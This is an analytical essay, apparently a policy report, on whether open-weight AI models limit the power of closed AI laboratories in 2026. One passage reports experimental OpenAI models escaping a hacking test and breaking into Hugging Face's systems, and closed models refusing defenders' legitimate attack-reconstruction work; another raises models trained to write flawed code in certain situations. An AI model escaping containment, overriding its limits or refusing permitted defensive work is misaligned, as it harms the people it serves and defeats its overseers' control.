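DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have less to sell besides their models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that keeping a disruptive technology secret gives only a temporary advantage. He described publishing as more a cultural choice than a commercial one, and thought it helped attract good people. Publishing the models also gets them into firms that would never send their data to China. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service, and told Reuters that it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American companies, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). This kind of use gives the developer a reputation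 abroad but not necessarily any revenue.

These reasons may not last. Alibaba already keeps some of its strongest models closed, such as Qwen2.5-Max, released in January 2025. Z.ai sold shares to the public in January 2026, and its new shareholders may ask why it gives away a product that other companies can then rent out. Lichtenberg (2026), an editor at *Fortune*, noted that President Xi Jinping was speaking up for openness in July 2026, as Huang was in America, but the Chinese government could change its mind. If it decided that the country's best models were too valuable to share, it could stop several of the main publishers at once.

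Safety concerns can also delay a release. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss, its open-weight model, twice in the summer of 2025. Sam Altman said the company wanted more tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back."

### Meta closes its models and opens them again

Meta was the best-known Western publisher of open models from 2023, when it released the first Llama model. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that releasing open models cost Meta little because its business did not depend on selling access to them. But on 8 April 2026 Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, only in closed form. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break with Llama, which had a middling reception.

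Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow. The Next Web (2026) suspected that Meta wanted to keep its designs from rivals while it was behind them. Meta had a lot of money at stake, having paid $14.3 billion the previous year for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's head to run its own AI work.

Meta began to return to open weights on 10 August, when it published Muse Glimmer, the model for home computers. It also promised to open its strongest model, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). In an essay, Zuckerberg argued that a few companies should not control powerful AI. He presented open American models as the way to compete with DeepSeek and Moonshot, and asked Washington for support (Fortune, 2026). Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer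 model* quotes his phrase "balance of power as the foundation of safety", but suggests that he mainly wanted to be part of the conversation.

Meta released the promised model, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October, nine weeks after announcing it. Three days earlier it had released Muse Wonder, a stronger model that it kept closed. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, observed that Meta makes no money directly from either model, since it has no cloud business and no sales force for large firms. Meta therefore loses little revenue by giving a model away, and would lose little by stopping. The company went from open to closed and back in about six months, and the developers who had built on Llama had no say in it.

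### Chips, download sites and routers

Publishing a model doesn't guarantee that anyone can use it. Moonshot ran out of servers for new subscribers within days of releasing Kimi K3, and American export rules limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Open weights partly solve this problem, since a hosting company with better chips can run the model instead. But such hosts are concentrated in a few places. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China about 15%. Only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with the right chips. A government that controls the chips can limit the use of large open models even though anyone may copy the files.

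The files mostly come from Hugging Face, which has more than 18 million users and holds over 3 million models. Nvidia agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy it for $12.93 billion. The companies still expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027 if regulators allow it (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026). The US Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a basic channel for distributing AI, and whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt rivals (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026).

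Huang promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. WhatsApp's founders also made sincere promises, but those didn't bind Facebook. A promise also depends on who is in charge. Huang left his post on 12 November, and the board reinstated him eleven days later.

Nvidia would have little reason to remove models from Hugging Face, because they help it sell chips. It could more easily make its own hardware the most convenient choice, for example in one-click tools for running models. Publishers could then move to another site, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, but most Western developers look for models on Hugging Face first.

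Routing services could also steer customers towards one supplier if they chose models on the customers' behalf. Stripe, a payments company, confirmed in August 2026 that it was buying one such service, OpenRouter, for a reported $7.5 billion or more (Dina, 2026, in *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+*). But a developer can replace a router about as easily as a model, and Albergotti (2026), in *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion*, thought many companies might come to offer routing on similar terms.

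Publishers can also restrict use through licences. Meta's licence for Llama 4 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask its permission, and denies companies based in the European Union the right to use the models. Google reserves the right in its Gemma 3 terms to restrict use "remotely or otherwise". The ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, complained in November 2025 that many American laboratories released smaller models under tighter licences than Chinese ones. Such terms matter to a bank's lawyers, but they do not stop someone who already has the file and is willing to ignore them.

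### What Washington has considered

American officials have discussed restricting Chinese models since at least 2025. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarises an Axios account of several plans that went nowhere:

- The Commerce Department looked at putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have cut Americans off from their technology unless the government granted a licence.
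- Another plan would have made American companies that host Chinese models guarantee their security and pay if attackers compromised them.
- Commerce officials also drafted rules against Chinese open models under laws meant to protect supply chains.

Officials who worried about innovation blocked these ideas, but several of them had left by July 2026. Those who remained preferred to discourage Chinese models gradually, through government purchasing rules, security warnings and the threat of the Entity List. One source told Axios that this would be "slower and more durable" than a ban.

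The argument intensified after Kimi K3 came out that month. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building it by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, or training it on that model's answers. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions. The White House has not banned Chinese open models, but it was still considering a ban in late August, according to *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026).

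In November Reuters reported a milder proposal that would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they used Chinese models. Three people told the agency that officials had discussed the plan, but it was unclear whether it had much support. Such a rule would embarrass large consumer brands but hardly affect small software firms. Large firms spend the most on AI, however, so if the rule deterred them from using Chinese models, OpenAI and Anthropic would have less reason to worry about losing their business. Two Republican committee chairmen in the House have also questioned Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor about their use of such models. One of the government's own websites used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

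American open models have had gentler treatment. In 2026 the administration exempted them from pre-release testing, but it has done less to encourage them. *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (Stan, 2026) reports that a 24-page national security strategy named 15 critical technologies and did not mention open weights, although the strategy's lists did not claim to be complete.

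### The security case and the July letter

The case for restriction starts from Altman's point that nobody can recall a published model. The publisher of an open model can't cut off a dangerous customer or fix a weakness for every user, as a closed provider can, and users can cheaply remove the model's safeguards. Some officials also fear that Beijing wants American firms to become dependent on Chinese models. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said that risks remain even when a firm runs a Chinese model on its own machines. For example, the model might have learned to write flawed code in certain situations, and inspecting its parameters can't yet rule that out.

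The first of these arguments applies to Meta's models as much as to Moonshot's. Testing before release also matters more for open models, because their developers can't correct a mistake afterwards. Exempting American open models from testing therefore makes more sense as a policy on competition with China than as one on dangerous capabilities.

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and Hugging Face, replied with a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They conceded that a publisher loses control of its model and that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can find and fix weaknesses in a model they can examine, and that relying on a few closed models would create "single points of failure". They also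 wanted the law to punish unlawful copying but not to ban distillation in general, since developers routinely use it to improve their own models.

The signatories relied heavily on a comparison with open-source software, which they credited with supporting most of the internet. The comparison is limited because nobody can read a model's billions of parameters the way programmers read code to find a faulty line. Programmers can also send a correction to every computer that uses a program, while users of an altered model may never install the publisher's repair. The signatories' argument about competition is stronger, and 2026 prices support it.

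The Next Web pointed out in *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* (2026) that all the main signatories had something to gain. Nvidia sells chips to everyone, and Meta and Mistral publish models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which would have gained most from restrictions on Chinese rivals, did not sign at first. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, had just accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". Sources told Axios that large AI companies or their allies brought officials proposals against open models every few months.

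OpenAI signed a day later, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 names by 3 August, including Google and Amazon but not Anthropic. The letter never mentions China or Moonshot, so a company could sign it and still favour action against Chinese models. OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned Washington about those models (Lichtenberg).

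### What a ban could not undo

Meta learned in 2023 how hard it is to withdraw a model. It had given the first Llama only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody posted the files for anyone to download. Meta sent legal notices to sites that carried them, but copies kept circulating. Kimi K3, Qwen and DeepSeek's models are now on far more machines, in many countries. Firms have also built on them. Cursor's maker based its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and Thomson Reuters says it has substantially retrained the Qwen model it uses.

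Gomes argues that if one country restricted open-weight models, their use would move to places that nobody supervises. He cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden AI tools. That is weak evidence about open weights, because staff can open a forbidden chatbot in seconds but need a server to run a large model. He proposes building checks into chips to prove what software they are running. This could make open models safer, but whoever controlled the checks would also gain power over people who run a model on their own machine.

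An American ban would do the most damage to the open models that closed providers worry about. Hosting companies have offices, contracts and servers that a government can find, so they would probably drop a banned model within days. Few of their customers could afford a machine that can run Kimi K3. A programmer running Qwen on his own graphics card would hardly be affected, but users like him put little pressure on OpenAI's prices. Export controls on encryption failed partly because PGP ran on any PC, while most of the largest open models need more powerful hardware.

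Published models also fall behind. If every publisher stopped releasing models and closed models kept improving at their present rate, the 4.4-month gap that Mozilla estimated would grow to 16.4 months after a year. Closed models could then manage tasks about seven times as long as open models could, up from 1.7 times. Developers would keep adapting the old models, which would slow the decline. The old models would still answer most everyday questions and limit what anyone could charge for answering them, but they would no longer compete for the harder work that customers spend most on.

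## Whether open-weight models can limit concentrated power

Open-weight models helped push down some of OpenAI's prices in 2026, but a provider that loses control of its prices can keep other kinds of power. It can set the rules for its users, read what they type, hold capabilities that nobody else has and influence the governments that regulate it.

An open model a few months behind the closed ones weakens some of these powers much more than others. Someone who wants private help with a speech can usually get it from such a model, but a government worried about foreign spies needs one as good as whatever the spies might have.

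### Rules for users

The provider of a closed model decides which requests the model refuses, and can close a user's account or retire the model. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using that version as long as they have a machine to run it, and can retrain it to answer questions it used to refuse.

Hugging Face needed that freedom in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broke into its systems. Its staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from the logs. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), leading closed models refused because their safety rules classed the work as hacking, so the staff used Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2. Hrant Kostanyan, who wrote the article, works for Reflection, which signed the July letter in favour of open weights. But the break-in is not in dispute, and The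 Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI has admitted it could have reacted sooner.

Closed providers can solve this problem by making exceptions for defenders. In September OpenAI said that at first only trusted testers would have access to the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). But OpenAI then decides whom to trust, whereas Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission.

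Open models come with their developers' rules too. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, call this "value-encoding power" and give the example of DeepSeek, which users found would not discuss Tiananmen Square. Someone who replaces ChatGPT with a DeepSeek model swaps an American company's rules for a Chinese company's. But other people can change an open model's rules. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer such questions, so even people who couldn't retrain a model could use one without that restriction.

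This does little for people who stay with a closed provider. The users most eager to escape its rules include hackers and fraudsters. The provider may be glad to lose them, so their departure gives it no reason to relax the rules for everyone else.

### Who can read the questions

Privacy is the strongest argument for open models. In the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation imagines a dissident planning a protest on her laptop. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her plans, a government can demand them, and an employee or spy can steal them. She may also be unable to pay for those services, since they usually require a card from a trusted bank. Gladstein's foundation has trained activists to use AI, and some have built apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for communicating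 when the internet goes down.

Gladstein calls open weights the only safe way for such people to use AI, but he admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the personal agents they need. Better models need a computer or graphics card that can cost thousands of dollars. If they rent an open model instead, the hosting company can read their questions, although they can choose a company in a country whose government has no interest in them. Gladstein also writes that "no one can stop you from downloading a local model" from a site like Hugging Face, but governments can make it harder, as China did when it blocked Hugging Face in 2023.

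A local model protects only the questions a dissident asks it. If a colleague pastes her plan into ChatGPT to translate it, OpenAI has the plan, just as Google had about half of Benjamin Mako Hill's correspondence because his friends used Gmail.

The Human Rights Foundation has also asked what dissidents risk by relying on an open model from Z.ai, a company based in an authoritarian state. Z.ai can't see what they ask when they run the model on their own machines, but the model may still give slanted or bad advice on subjects that matter to Beijing.

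Dictatorships can download open models too, and they can more easily afford servers for the largest ones than a dissident can. Researchers cited in a Human Rights Foundation newsletter warn that authoritarian states gain new tools for censorship and surveillance when they control all the technology behind their AI. Open weights help dissidents keep information private, but they don't necessarily make them more powerful than the police.

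There is little sign that local AI has made closed providers collect less data from people who don't use it. WhatsApp could adopt Signal's encryption because its servers only had to pass messages on, but a chatbot's servers have to process a question to answer it. Special hardware can prevent the company that runs the servers from reading the questions, and in 2024 Apple introduced such servers for its AI features. If the large chatbot providers did the same, they would protect far more people than local models do.

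### Weaknesses that two companies kept secret

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Each company had found them separately while testing unreleased models. They consulted the American government about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and said the public faced no immediate threat. The newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

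Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at risk. The December weaknesses do affect cryptography in use, which is a good reason for secrecy. But secrecy means that some people at two companies, and the officials they have told, know which parts of the internet's security are weak, while most people who depend on it do not.

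An open model can help a small firm find and replace the older cryptography in its software. But the firm can't use the model to work out which algorithm to replace first unless the model can find the weaknesses itself. Even brief exclusive knowledge of a weakness can matter, because someone who uses it to break an encryption method can read messages he has been collecting for years.

The companies may not be the only ones with this knowledge for long. Two laboratories found weaknesses independently within a few months, so a third could probably do it too. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves pointed out that laboratories outside the United States also do such research.

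The usual comparisons between open and closed models leave out unreleased models, such as the ones that found the weaknesses described in the announcement. Mozilla's estimate that open models trail by 4.4 months covers only closed models that the public can use, so open models trail the strongest ones by more than that. The laboratories also use their own models for programming and research, so a company with the best unreleased model has the best help in building the next one, and the company's lead may grow.

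### If progress speeds up

A lag measured in months can hide a growing difference in ability. Mozilla's two estimates, a lag of 4.4 months and tasks about 1.7 times as long for closed models, imply that the length of task a model can manage doubles about every 5.7 months, because

closed models' advantage = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time),

and 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.7) is about 1.7. Suppose AI research speeds up but open models stay 4.4 months behind. The last column adds three months during which a closed company uses its best model only internally.

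| Speed of progress | Doubling time | Advantage over open models, released models only | Advantage including three months of internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 5.7 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| Twice as fast | 2.9 months | 2.9 times | 6 times |
| Four times as fast | 1.4 months | 8.4 times | 36 times |

If open models stay 4.4 months behind the best released closed models, the gap in what they can do will widen as AI progress speeds up. At today's pace, when the best open model can do a week's work unaided, the best released closed model can do a little under two weeks' work. At four times that pace, the released closed model could do more than eight weeks' work, and the best unreleased model could do about eight months' work.

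People who use AI to answer letters would lose nothing, because their model would keep improving too. The lead matters most in contests, such as finding a weakness in a rival's network before the rival repairs it or discovering a drug first.

The lag might not stay at 4.4 months. If developers of open models also worked four times as fast, they would cover the same distance in 1.1 months, and closed models would keep their present 1.7-fold advantage. Open-model developers can use AI in their own research, and some distil closed models. But they cannot distil a model that a company keeps to itself, and most have fewer chips for running AI researchers. If the closed laboratories begin to hold back their best models for longer, the lag will probably grow.

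### Attackers use open models too

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers used programs that security teams had developed to test their own defences, and ran them on "cheap, capable open models" or through access bought from illegal resellers.

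Defenders of open weights reply that one should judge a model by its marginal risk, which Kostanyan explains as the new capability its release creates, rather than every harm somebody could do with it. The NCSC's findings partly support him. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency saw. The illegal resellers also show that some attackers would manage without open models. Smith and colleagues cite research that attributes many harms to how capable and widely available AI is, whether or not it is open.

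A model can raise the number of attacks without giving anyone a new capability. Suppose an attack on a small firm succeeds once in 200 attempts and brings in $20,000, so each attempt is worth an average of $100. A skilled criminal whose time costs $300 per attempt would leave small firms alone, but attacking them becomes profitable if an AI agent can make the same attempt for $5. The NCSC listed lower cost, along with speed and scale, among the changes AI had brought. An estimate of marginal risk has to include attacks that become worthwhile because they are cheaper, but exclude any that criminals would have made with closed models or without AI.

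Cheap AI also helps defenders find weaknesses. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that Linux kernel programmers had fixed more than a thousand in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But David Chismon, one of the agency's senior technologists, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

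The lag between closed and open models gives defenders some time. If Anthropic and OpenAI had released the models that found the cryptographic weaknesses on the day of their announcement, and open models had matched them 4.4 months later, the open models would arrive in mid-April 2027. By then, the two companies might still be moving their less critical systems to the new standards, and many smaller organisations would hardly have started. Outsiders, including criminals, could then look for the weaknesses themselves. The real delay might be quite different, because the 4.4-month figure comes from general tests of ability, not from cryptographic research.

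The sooner an open model matches the closed ones in a dangerous capability, the shorter the laboratories' monopoly on it, but the less time defenders have. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends deciding model by model. It lists the spread of power among the benefits of open weights, but argues that such benefits can't settle whether a developer should publish a particular model.

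### A fallback for governments and firms

A provider has influence over a government that needs its models, and an open model reduces that need. *Sovereign AI*, a post by Mozilla's AI company, advises organisations to keep an open model ready even if they normally use a closed one, because providers can cut off access. The company makes a tool for switching between models, so it benefits from this advice, but the reasoning is sound.

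Suppose a ministry gets work worth 100 a year from a closed model, and an open model would do work worth 85 and cost 5 to run. The open model would give the ministry a net benefit of 80, so the ministry will stay with the closed provider only while the price and the harm from bad terms total less than 20. Without the open model, it would accept any total below 100. If the open model fell behind until its work was worth only 40, the limit would rise to 65. An open model therefore protects the ministry best on tasks that open models already do well.

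The threat to switch also has to be believable. Newham council won better terms from Microsoft by seriously considering open-source software. A ministry that has never tried running an open model will find it harder to win better terms from its AI provider.

The Tony Blair Institute argues that countries that can't build the largest models can still compete by building on open ones. Ukraine, for example, chose Google's Gemma as the basis for its national language model. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, warns that Europeans who adopt Chinese open models uncritically will replace one dependency with another. Beijing can't switch off a model that a European ministry has already downloaded, but the ministry would still depend on a Chinese company for the next version.

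Countries that want the best closed models have to accept more conditions. OpenAI's partnerships with foreign governments need American approval and require the partner to invest in American infrastructure, according to The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”*. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) notes that technology companies also sell governments "sovereign" AI and may come to decide what the word means. A government can compare these offers with an open model.

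Having an open model to fall back on doesn't help a government that needs a company's knowledge. Officials who learn about weaknesses in the internet's security from two companies have a reason to stay on good terms with both. The government also has influence over the companies, since Anthropic and OpenAI consulted it before they announced anything. The publisher of an open model a few months behind theirs would not have had the same place in those discussions.

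Open weights have also created a rival lobby. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta organised or signed the July letter supporting open weights, and the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* opposes companies that ask the government to shut foreign open models out of the American market. Because officials hear from both sides, the closed laboratories find it harder to write the rules alone, but Nvidia, which already sells most of the chips those laboratories use, gains influence.

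### Who owns the chips and the tools

Some supporters of open models hope for long-term independence as well as better terms from dominant providers. *Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026), a post for the digital rights group Access Now, presents openness as a path to that independence and describes projects that give people more control over AI.

In 2024 David Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, argued that openness alone can't make users independent of the dominant providers. Even if a company publishes everything about a model, a few firms still own most of the computing capacity needed to train new ones and to run them for large numbers of people. Those firms also control many of the tools and channels that bring models to users. People who download a model can use it as they like, but they have no say in what the next one will be.

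Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, tested whether running models at home avoids this problem. They examined 7,681 changes that the maintainers of llama.cpp accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. Georgi Gerganov created llama.cpp so that people could run Meta's first Llama model on an ordinary processor, without an expensive Nvidia card. Independent volunteers made about 65% of the changes in its first months but only about 30% by 2026, when companies and the core team made the rest.

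The program now supports 17 kinds of hardware, but contributors have put the most work into Nvidia's, with about 800 changes to the code for its chips, compared with 420 for Apple's and 280 for Intel's. In February 2026 the founding team joined Hugging Face. Nvidia already makes the most popular chips for running the models. If it completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it will also own the main site for downloading them and employ the core developers of the leading program for running them.

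Lee and colleagues are right that this gives Nvidia and Hugging Face influence over local AI, but that influence is limited. Because llama.cpp is open source, others could continue developing it if Nvidia neglected rival chips. Several companies compete to host the same large models, which stops any one of them from dictating terms. Widder, West and Whittaker's argument applies better to training. As *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts it, a developer that publishes only the weights has "redistributed an artifact without redistributing the capacity to produce or contest it."

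Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, accepts that the leading firms are powerful but expects others to gain some ability from what those firms publish. Competition for technological leadership gives companies reasons to keep publishing, and the firms that build on their models learn from them. DeepSeek and Moonshot became serious rivals to American laboratories partly through such shared research, but they also had many chips.

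### Other checks on the laboratories

Competition law can stop a provider from buying its rivals or tying up its customers. The Justice Department's questions about Nvidia and Hugging Face directly concern the control of distribution that worries Lee and colleagues. But cases take years. The government sued Google over search in October 2020 and got a decision on remedies in September 2025, more than 13 times as long as the current lag between open and closed models. Competition law also generally allows a company to get far ahead of its rivals by building better products.

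Audits can cover unreleased models that open-weight models can't match. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release, with the companies' agreement. An auditor with ongoing access could learn about a dangerous capability without making it public. The public would have to trust the auditor, whereas anyone with the hardware can repeat a test on an open model. Kostanyan complains that closed laboratories "grade their own work", and audits would partly address this without the risks of publishing the models.

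Governments can also pay for computing capacity. In 2022 an international group of researchers used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has about 16 times as many, so a public project would now need a much larger budget to compete. Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* proposes that governments jointly build an alternative to the big cloud companies, buy from it and tax the technology firms. Few countries could do this alone, and Brookings (2026) concluded that almost none can control every part of AI, from the chips to the applications. Researchers could still use a shared public supercomputer to train open models if Meta and the Chinese companies stopped publishing theirs.

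Employees can object to what a company is doing before outsiders know about it. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on AI for analysing military drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. It also promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, and he was back within five days. They were protecting their chief executive rather than the public, but few customers have had as much influence over a provider. If AI takes over more of the laboratories' research, the companies will need fewer of these employees, and their threats to leave will have less effect.

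Voters have a slower form of influence, but it doesn't depend on technical skill or on a company's need for their labour. They can elect legislators who require laboratories to report dangerous capabilities, fund public computing or give auditors a right of entry. But voters can't ask about something they don't know exists. The public learned of the cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026, when the companies and the government decided to announce them. A law could make such announcements compulsory.
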